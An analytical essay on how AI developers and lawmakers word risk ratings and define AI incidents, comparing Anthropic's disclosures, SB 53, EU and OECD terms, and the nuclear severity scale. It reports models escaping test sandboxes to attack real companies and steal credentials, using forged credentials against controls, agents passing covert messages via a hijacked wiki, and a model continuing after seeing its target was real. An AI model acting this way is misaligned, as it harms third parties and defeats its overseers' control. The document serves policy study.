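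The words are also easy to mix up. When Anthropic published its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June, the summary described the alignment risk as "low". The company corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a section that begins on page 52. In August it raised the rating itself to "low", so a reader who had seen only the uncorrected summary would have found no change.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) accurately reported that the August change was from "very low" to "low" and followed recent cybersecurity incidents. But Anthropic raised the rating for the unusual reason that it was less sure of its arguments for "very low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) quotes the company as saying that those arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

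There is a good mathematical reason for this, although it looks like the confusion between likelihood and confidence that troubles the IPCC. Suppose a company puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, then realises there is a one in ten chance that its reasoning is wrong and the true figure is 1%. Its overall estimate should now be 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 1%, or about 0.11%, which is 11 times as high. Doubt about a very low estimate of risk nearly always raises it. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed with the higher rating for this reason, and added that the assessment relied on a claim that one part of the risk was only "low", so the total could hardly be lower than that.

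A reader who sees only "low" can't tell whether the model became more dangerous or the company became less sure of its assessment. Under the standards that govern their wording, British analysts should also state when a judgement has changed from an earlier assessment. A developer could go further and say how much of the change came from new evidence about the model and how much from doubts about the method.

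A more basic obstacle to using the IPCC's likelihood terms here is that "very low" describes a level of risk, not a likelihood. As thezvi explains, Anthropic's August report defines risk as total expected harm, which combines the chance of each outcome with how bad it would be. A tiny chance of an immense disaster can have the same expected harm as a larger chance of a smaller one. "Very unlikely" could describe the chance of a disaster but not its severity.

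Even a term that describes only probability can be ambiguous. In its April update, Anthropic was mainly concerned with model actions that would greatly increase the likelihood of a later catastrophe, for example by half. Suppose, hypothetically, that the likelihood of that catastrophe is 2%, and that a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing something that raises it to 3%. The model then adds 0.001 × 1%, or 1 in 100,000, to the likelihood of catastrophe. A developer could use "very low" for either the chance of the action or the added chance of catastrophe, and readers would have to know which.

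### A developer is not the IPCC

IPCC scientists assess published research, most of it by other people, and must answer comments from outside experts. By contrast, an AI developer assesses its own product using evidence that is partly secret, and decides how much of the assessment to publish.

An outside review of Anthropic's first risk report, from February 2026, shows why this matters. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, which could speed up dangerous technologies. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months. The most sceptical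 answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

An employee who thought the chance was 49% would have had to tick the same box as one who thought it was zero, so the answers could not support the description "very low", however many employees responded. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

The wording hid other problems with the survey. Five of the 16 employees didn't choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers, then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had counted this missing answer as a no, and it expected the company to correct the report. Defining "unlikely" would not have prevented these problems, and the survey did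 define it.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of research. So the rating was probably right, although Anthropic hadn't published enough evidence to establish it. A single phrase such as "very low" can't convey both of those judgments. METR conveyed both by separately assessing, for each of Anthropic's main claims, the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed.

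Outside review of this kind would help readers more than a list of terms, but it is far from the IPCC's process. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR wants to limit that power to redactions in future. The IPCC also involves interested parties, since governments approve its summary line by line, but they do so in front of one another, and none of them owns what is being assessed. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so when it came out.

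The IPCC's rating of scientific agreement might also have been useful in August. Anthropic had its own model Mythos 5 review a draft of the report using internal documents and messages, and published the review. According to The Next Web, the review describes the decision to raise the risk rating as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. Readers who saw only the risk rating, "low", would have assumed that everybody agreed. An IPCC chapter team this divided would be expected to report low or medium agreement.

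### False precision and incentives

The UK government still uses words instead of numbers to avoid the false precision that worried Kent's "poets", since most intelligence judgements don't come from quantitative data. AI developers are in much the same position. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic admits that its view of what its models can do relies increasingly on subjective judgement, because the models now do so well on the tests that produce clear results.

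Ranges would avoid most of this problem, as they do in intelligence work. Developers could use broad bands, each ten times as wide as the one below, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000". Even a band that broad would rule out most of the probabilities readers might imagine when they see "very low". Estimates are also possible without a past frequency. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, British officials estimate the likelihood of terrorist and cyber attacks by weighing the attackers' intent and capability against the vulnerability of their targets. They convert the result to a percentage to compare attacks with floods and other hazards. Developers could assess misuse of an AI model in a similar way, though they have more reason than officials to want a low estimate.

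Incentives are a bigger problem than precision. If a company published a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the figure would appear in headlines, lawsuits and its competitors' sales pitches, while a rival with the same risk could keep writing "very low". Voluntary disclosure of numbers puts the most candid company at a disadvantage, so a shared scale would help only if all the large developers had to use it.

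Forcing companies to give numbers might lead them to give small ones, since nobody can easily prove an estimate of a catastrophe wrong. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, that is consistent with both an estimate of one in a million and an estimate of one in ten. Developers could make their forecasting easier to check by also forecasting smaller events. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 11 months on platforms that outside contractors used. It wrote that this discovery increased the likelihood of "other, similar issues unknown to us". It could have given a probability that it would find another such gap within a year. After a few dozen such forecasts, outsiders would know whether events the company gave a 20% chance happened about 20% of the time.

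The contractor platforms also show that no scale can do much when the evidence is incomplete. In February, Anthropic rated the relevant risk "very low" without considering those platforms. It now says the rating should have been "low". A percentage would have been wrong for the same reason, although readers could have seen how large the error was.

Vague wording gives developers discretion over their commitments as well as their estimates. Safety frameworks set out when a company must add safeguards, but their thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. No major developer does well at defining how much risk it would tolerate. In April, Anthropic said it would probably replace the phrase "significantly help" in its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. It has now done so, and the threshold covers models that can "functionally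 substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give dangerous people significant help but don't meet the new threshold.

This change could be the clarification Anthropic had promised, or it could weaken the rule just as the company's models were reaching it. Outsiders can judge such changes only if companies publish each one and the reasons for it. Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, still takes these documents seriously but no longer reads them literally. He expects developers to find a way around a threshold if a model crosses it harmlessly, and to respond to an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. A probability scale wouldn't settle the matter, because "functionally substitute" describes what a model can do, not how likely something is.

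### Using only a confidence scale

If developers can't agree on numbers for future harm, they could grade their evidence instead. The IPCC tells its authors to do this when they understand a subject too poorly to give a likelihood. The British system may be easier to copy. Analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low based on their information, the rigour of their analysis, and how complex and changeable the situation is. They also explain in a sentence or two where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

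Such a rating could tell readers how reliable an alignment assessment is, a question that Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, discusses. Anthropic argued in April that if Mythos Preview had coherent goals that conflicted with its developer's, the alignment assessment would probably have detected them. A reader who hears only that testers found nothing will probably confuse how reliable the assessment is with how dangerous the model is.

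A confidence rating shows how much to trust an answer, but readers also need the answer itself. A rating alone may also sound like a sales pitch, as in "We have high confidence in the safety of this model", and companies choosing their own ratings would have an incentive to choose "high". The explanatory sentences are harder to inflate because they have to name the evidence. For the February report on automated research, they might have read: "Our confidence is low. This judgement depends mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and the survey could not distinguish a 1% chance from a 49% chance." A legislator could understand that without a glossary and would know what to ask the company next.

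## Defined terms for AI incidents in law and in severity scales

Words for events, such as "escape", need definitions. A percentage beside the word wouldn't show whether a model broke through a barrier or used a connection that somebody had left open. Legislators have begun to write some definitions, because a law that requires companies to report incidents has to specify what an incident is. Small differences in wording can have large effects once a legal duty depends on a term.

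### California's "critical safety incident"

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law's text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, defines a critical safety incident in four parts (*California Senate Bill 53*, 2025). The table applies each part to the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models.

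| What the law covers | The OpenAI case | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or changing or taking them, that results in death or injury | No reported access to weights and no injuries | No |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | A cyberattack that no human directed, but no reported damage on that scale | No |
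| "Loss of control" of a model that causes death or injury | No injuries | No |
| A model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | The models got round OpenAI's controls; the other conditions are open to dispute | Arguable |

The parts that require harm are easy to apply, since anyone can check whether a person died. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", but that doesn't matter in this case, because the clause can't apply without a death or injury, however little control OpenAI had. "Property" includes intangible property, so stolen data counts towards the billion-dollar threshold, though few thefts would come close to it.

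Only the law's clause on deception can apply without actual harm. *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED, reported that companies must disclose only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". Neither statement quite matches the law's text. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. OpenAI had designed its test to measure how well models could hack their assigned targets, and models first gained unintended internet access during a training run, before that test began.

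OpenAI may still have had no duty to report. SB 53 doesn't define "deceptive techniques" either. The agents used forged credentials on OpenAI's own systems, and the company could argue that this fooled some software without deceiving the developer. It is easier to argue that the event showed an increased risk of catastrophe, because OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot". All of this assumes that the models are "frontier models", which the law defines as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. KQED's conclusion may well be right, but the reason would be the meaning of "deceptive" and might not involve the testing exclusion at all.

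The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, does contain the broad exemption that KQED described. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would require developers to report events that kill at least ten people or cause $100 million in damage. They would also have to report a loss of control, a model that sabotages an order to shut down, and a model that conceals its abilities or actions from monitors. They would have to report these events only when they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI was running a structured test in July, so the bill might not have required a report on the incident that its sponsors cited as an example.

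Even when an event meets California's definition, the public learns little about it. The state's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary of anonymous, combined information. A developer that decides an event doesn't qualify doesn't have to file a report or explain its decision. Members of the public can also submit reports, though the office doesn't have to review them.

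### "Serious incident" and "hazard" in Europe and at the OECD

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets reporting deadlines that depend on the type of incident. A company that signs the code has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The five-day category includes "cyberattacks" by name and doesn't require a death, so the Hugging Face attack seems to fit it much better than it fits California's law.

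But the code takes its definition of "serious incident" from the EU's AI Act, and the Act's reporting duty begins only when a model goes on the market. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that OpenAI never released the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The duty may still apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and the code commits companies to tracking incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". A statement that the attack was not a "serious incident" under EU law could therefore depend far more on a model's release date than on what the model did.

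TNW mainly covers an odder case, in which OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in roughly 18,000 posts. OpenAI confirmed this in September, after outside researchers found the posts, and called it misalignment. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated any measurable harm. None of the EU's deadlines clearly applies to a model that behaves in a way nobody intended but does no damage. OpenAI filed a report anyway, and the European Commission wouldn't say when it received the report.

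The EU code also has a glossary, and some of its definitions would surprise a reader who knew the terms from elsewhere. "(Self-)exfiltration of model weights" includes mere access to the weights, and it covers theft by a human as well as a model copying itself. "Deception" means behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others", including behaviour that undermines oversight. That definition makes the argument that OpenAI's agents used deceptive techniques much stronger. The same conduct could count as deception under the EU code but not under California law.

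The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has simpler terms. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) separates events by whether harm occurred. An "AI incident" leads directly or indirectly to harm to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An "AI hazard" could plausibly lead to one of these harms, and near misses count as hazards. More severe incidents are "serious incidents", and one that disrupts a whole community or society is a "disaster".

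Financial and reputational damage to an organisation counts as harm to property, so the Hugging Face attack was an incident. The requested escape by Mythos Preview was a hazard at most. An agent's attempt to plant malicious code in a public project during the AISI test was also a hazard at most, if AISI is right that no harm followed. These classifications are easy to explain, and no exemption for testing complicates them. But in ordinary English a hazard is a standing danger, like a wet floor, and most people would call a failed attack an incident. The European terms for side effects failed because readers similarly kept the meanings they already had.

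Applying the terms is also harder than defining them. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to label news stories. Its *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* groups 11 articles about flaws in Gemini that Google had since fixed. The monitor labelled ten of them "AI Incident" and one "AI Hazard". It gave the correct reason for the hazard label, which was that no article had reported actual harm. For one of the incident labels, it noted that there were no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws but cited a "concrete and significant" danger, which the published definition counts as a hazard.

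### Degrees of losing control

SB 53 does not define "loss of control", and other documents define it in incompatible ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared two definitions that large groups of experts had agreed on. The EU code defines it as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

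A model that cheats on a test arguably fits the EU wording, because its user couldn't reliably direct it. So does a coding assistant that wiped a company's database after being told to change nothing. Neither case fits the Safety Report's wording, because people had no trouble regaining control. A journalist could truthfully write that companies have already lost control of their models, or that they have not, depending on which definition the journalist used. A US Senate bill is broader still, covering any system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators.

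Definitions of loss of control from other industries did not help. In cybersecurity, the term can mean unauthorised access to personal data, and in the car industry, it can mean that a vehicle swings away from the driver's intended path. Stix and colleagues feared that, because of the confusion, people might raise the alarm over minor events and so make the public sceptical of serious ones, or might fail to recognise an early warning.

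One proposal divides loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and has the most severe outcomes possible, such as human extinction.

To find the boundaries, they read 130 works on AI risk and found 40 scenarios that matched at least one of four definitions. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. They plotted these by severity and by persistence, which is how hard it would be to interrupt the harm. They took the line between a deviation and bounded loss of control from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which classifies a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it costs at least $1 billion. Adjusted for inflation, that is about $1.4 billion.

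By that measure the Hugging Face attack was a deviation, since neither company has reported losses anywhere near the threshold. The scheme would settle some arguments, but it has a flaw that matters for AI in particular. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence, so their graph can't separate the two. Suppose a model had copied its weights to a computer that its developer couldn't reach, and had done nothing since. The incident would count as a deviation because its cost so far would be close to zero, even though it would be very hard to contain, which a deviation is not supposed to be. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries aren't exact.

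The Institute for Security and Technology's vocabulary lists warning signs of loss of control, whether or not they cause damage. In April 2026, the institute matched these signs to conduct described in the Mythos Preview card. It labeled searching for credentials "unauthorized resource acquisition" and shutting down more jobs than a user had asked for "goal misgeneralization". These labels let an analyst treat a harmless event as an important sign. They would do little to help a newspaper reader, who would already understand "shut down more jobs than the user asked for".

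### The nuclear precedent

Since 1990, nuclear regulators have used a public severity scale with seven levels, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Regulators rate events with no safety significance at 0 and call them "deviations", a word Stix and colleagues use for losses of up to $1.4 billion.

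The International Atomic Energy Agency maintains the scale, but officials in the country concerned rate each event. They assess its effects on people and the environment, the loss of radiological barriers and control inside the site, and how far the plant's layers of protection failed. The highest of the three results becomes the rating. Failed protection alone can put an event at level 3, a "serious incident", even if no radiation got out and nobody was harmed. A near accident at a power station with no safety provisions left is one example. Under SB 53, a comparable near accident with an AI model would probably not be reportable.

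The accident at Fukushima in Japan showed the scale's weaknesses. The tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011. Japan's regulator gave the accident a provisional 4 the next day, raised it to 5 on 18 March, and raised it to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. France's nuclear safety authority had already spoken of a 6 on 15 March. Most of the radiation had escaped in March, so the final increase reflected better estimates of what had already happened. Anyone who followed only the number would have thought the plant was getting much worse in April. The rise in Anthropic's risk rating from "very low" to "low" could mislead readers in the same way, because it came largely from doubts about the earlier assessment.

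The new rating also put Fukushima at the same level as Chernobyl, the only other accident rated 7, and headlines around the world compared the two. Japan's regulator estimated that Fukushima had released about a tenth as much radiation as Chernobyl. The top level has no upper limit, so the rating doesn't show that difference.

The headlines are evidence about journalists and don't measure what the public understands by "level 7". The public may well misunderstand it, because most readers in the IPCC experiments misjudged simple terms even when the sentence included the range, and a scale with tenfold steps is harder to follow. Researchers could test this by showing people a rating before and after a revision and asking whether the plant had become more dangerous in between.

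The upper levels of the nuclear scale also depend on an estimate of how much radioactive material escaped, but no single quantity measures AI incidents as different as stolen credentials, a failed shutdown and a death. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* therefore covers 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from "negligible" to "catastrophic". A language model rates the incidents, and the tracker's developers report that its ratings agree with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. But "negligible" includes cases with no reported harm of that kind, so a near miss could be rated "negligible" on all 13, however close it came to disaster.

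### Proposals since the Hugging Face attack

Since July 2026, governments have done more about procedures than about vocabulary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an episode that Anthropic disclosed in October. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August.

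The White House's new AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents. How much companies must disclose will depend on what "incident" means. The State Department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. By the OECD's definitions, the episode was probably a hazard at most. It clearly doesn't meet the parts of California's definition that require harm, and filling in a real form instead of a practice one is hard to call deceiving the developer.

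*Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to a new regulation in New York State and warns against looking only at the largest developers. It cites a demonstration in June in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a worm, a program that spreads from one device to the next. A definition that applies only to frontier models would not cover such a worm. In May, the developers' industry group, the Frontier Model Forum (2026), had called for "clearly scoped definitions of reportable events", while noting that not every incident will need a report.

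OpenAI promised its own disclosure framework in September, when it confirmed the wiki case. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide what to report, when and how.

### A glossary, a number or a form

A standard for public disclosures could be a glossary of defined words, a severity number, or a form with fixed fields. A glossary is the easiest to adopt because companies could start using one immediately without reorganising their reports. It would have kept OpenAI's first post from using "containment" in two senses. But people seldom look up ordinary words, and a company can change a glossary it controls. Anthropic narrowed its definition of a sandbox escape between April and August, and the new definition excluded its own incidents.

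Headlines would be more likely to keep a severity number than a definition, because journalists have no reason to replace "level 3" with a more exciting synonym. A number would also let readers compare cases. If the scale had a rule for failed protections, as the nuclear scale does, the AISI case could rank above Mythos Preview's escape, which was requested. The word "escape" alone suggests the opposite order. However, someone would first have to decide how to weigh different harms, such as stolen credentials and a deleted database, and the number still wouldn't tell readers what had happened.

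A form gives readers the facts about an incident, and official templates already exist. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) started with 88 possible criteria from four earlier frameworks. They kept those that appeared in at least three, added some that supplied essential details, and ended up with 29, of which seven are mandatory. The European Commission published a template in November 2025 that follows the code of practice, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The code requires information that includes dates, victims, the response and "the chain of events". These templates serve officials, and a public version could be much shorter, with five fields for the facts that readers most often got wrong in 2026.

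Here is such a form for the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, using only what the company reported that day:

| Field | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Mythos 5 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction given | Break into a fictional company's practice system and find a hidden item; no internet access, according to the prompt | The same task with a different fictional scenario | The same task with a different fictional scenario |
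| Barrier defeated or open | Internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake | Internet open by mistake |
| Systems reached | A real company's systems, including a live database | A public code library, 15 machines that ran the model's package, and a security company's systems | About 9,000 scanned targets and one company's application |
| Harm | Theft of credentials and other data | Malicious software on 15 machines; theft of one company's credentials | Unauthorised access to the application |
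| Who detected it | Anthropic, on 24 July | The library's automatic security system, which removed the package after about an hour; Anthropic found the incident on 24 July | Anthropic, on 24 July |

The detection field shows that the code library's security system had removed the malicious package long before Anthropic knew about it. The post's summary obscures this by stressing that the affected organisations hadn't noticed anything. The form also needs dates, because the earliest incidents were in April and Anthropic didn't find them until late July.

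The barrier field is ambiguous because it could refer to the test or to the victims. The models left the test through an open connection, but they then got past real companies' defences, including weak passwords. The form should therefore have a separate line for each. The line for the test needs three possible answers: defeated, open by mistake, and open deliberately. Anthropic later contrasted its own cases, where a mistake had left the internet available, with the AISI case, where testers had provided it deliberately. If the only choices were "defeated" and "open", both would be recorded as "open".

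Nothing in the form depends on what Claude believed, so Anthropic's September correction on that point would not have changed it, though the company would have had to add the deleted records and a column for the fourth incident. But the form also leaves out the most worrying facts. All four Opus 4.7 runs continued after the model had recognised that its target was real, and Mythos 5 went ahead after writing that its plan would be wrong on the real internet. A sixth field could record what each model did when evidence appeared that its target was real, leaving readers to draw their own conclusions about motives. The entry would be "continued" for Opus 4.7 and "stopped" for the research model.

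Fixed fields don't guarantee correct answers. The OECD's monitor has a field for the AI system's task. In its entry on these incidents, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), that field contains "Event/anomaly detection", although Claude's task was to break into a computer.

### Objections

Journalists will rephrase whatever a company publishes. The summary line of Fischer and Presta's article refers to "artificial intelligence breakouts", four months after Anthropic had explained that its own models got online through an open path. A form can't prevent this, but it can make the accurate version as easy to write as the dramatic one. For example, "Internet open by mistake" is four words long and needs no specialist knowledge. Health journalists often left out caveats that were in press releases, so companies should put the form at the top of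 a disclosure, where a reporter on deadline will see it.

Neutral terms can also hide how serious an event was. "Access outside the test" is accurate for the Hugging Face attack, but a reader who saw only that phrase might picture a model browsing a website. "Deviation" is worse because, by the Apollo threshold, it could describe an event that cost $1.3 billion. When KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute to imagine that a foreign state had broken into Hugging Face in the same way, he said, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage."

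This objection is right about how to describe harm, but less persuasive about how to describe causes. A neutral phrase for how a model got out avoids the false implications of "escape", but writers have no such reason to be neutral about what the model did next. "Stole credentials", "deleted records" and "attacked a company" are plain English and, in these cases, true. A standard that replaced them with "unintended effects on third-party systems" would be worse than no standard.

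Companies will also classify events in their own favour. In July, Anthropic viewed its incidents as mostly an operational failure, but that view lasted less than six weeks. Japan's first ratings of Fukushima suggest that governments have the same difficulty with their own events. A form helps because it separates facts from labels. Outsiders can argue about whether the Hugging Face attack meets California's definition only because OpenAI published so much about it. A company can still leave facts out or fail to notice an event, as in the wiki case.

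Legal rules can make omissions riskier. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incomplete information. The Commission has also tried to make candour less risky by saying that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That assurance doesn't bind customers or journalists, so companies will still have reasons to choose the mildest label available.

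Finally, an early definition may preserve a mistaken idea of the danger. California's SB 53, written in 2025, describes a model that deceives its developer. In 2026 hundreds of agents shared discoveries through a message board they had made for themselves, and SB 53 has no term for that. The law provides for a yearly review of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "critical safety incident".

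A mandatory definition has to be fairly narrow, or officials would get more trivial reports than they could handle. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) looks at nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries and considers how voluntary channels and reports of near misses can work alongside mandatory thresholds. With a voluntary channel, people could report the wiki case and the visa applications before anyone had agreed on what to call them.
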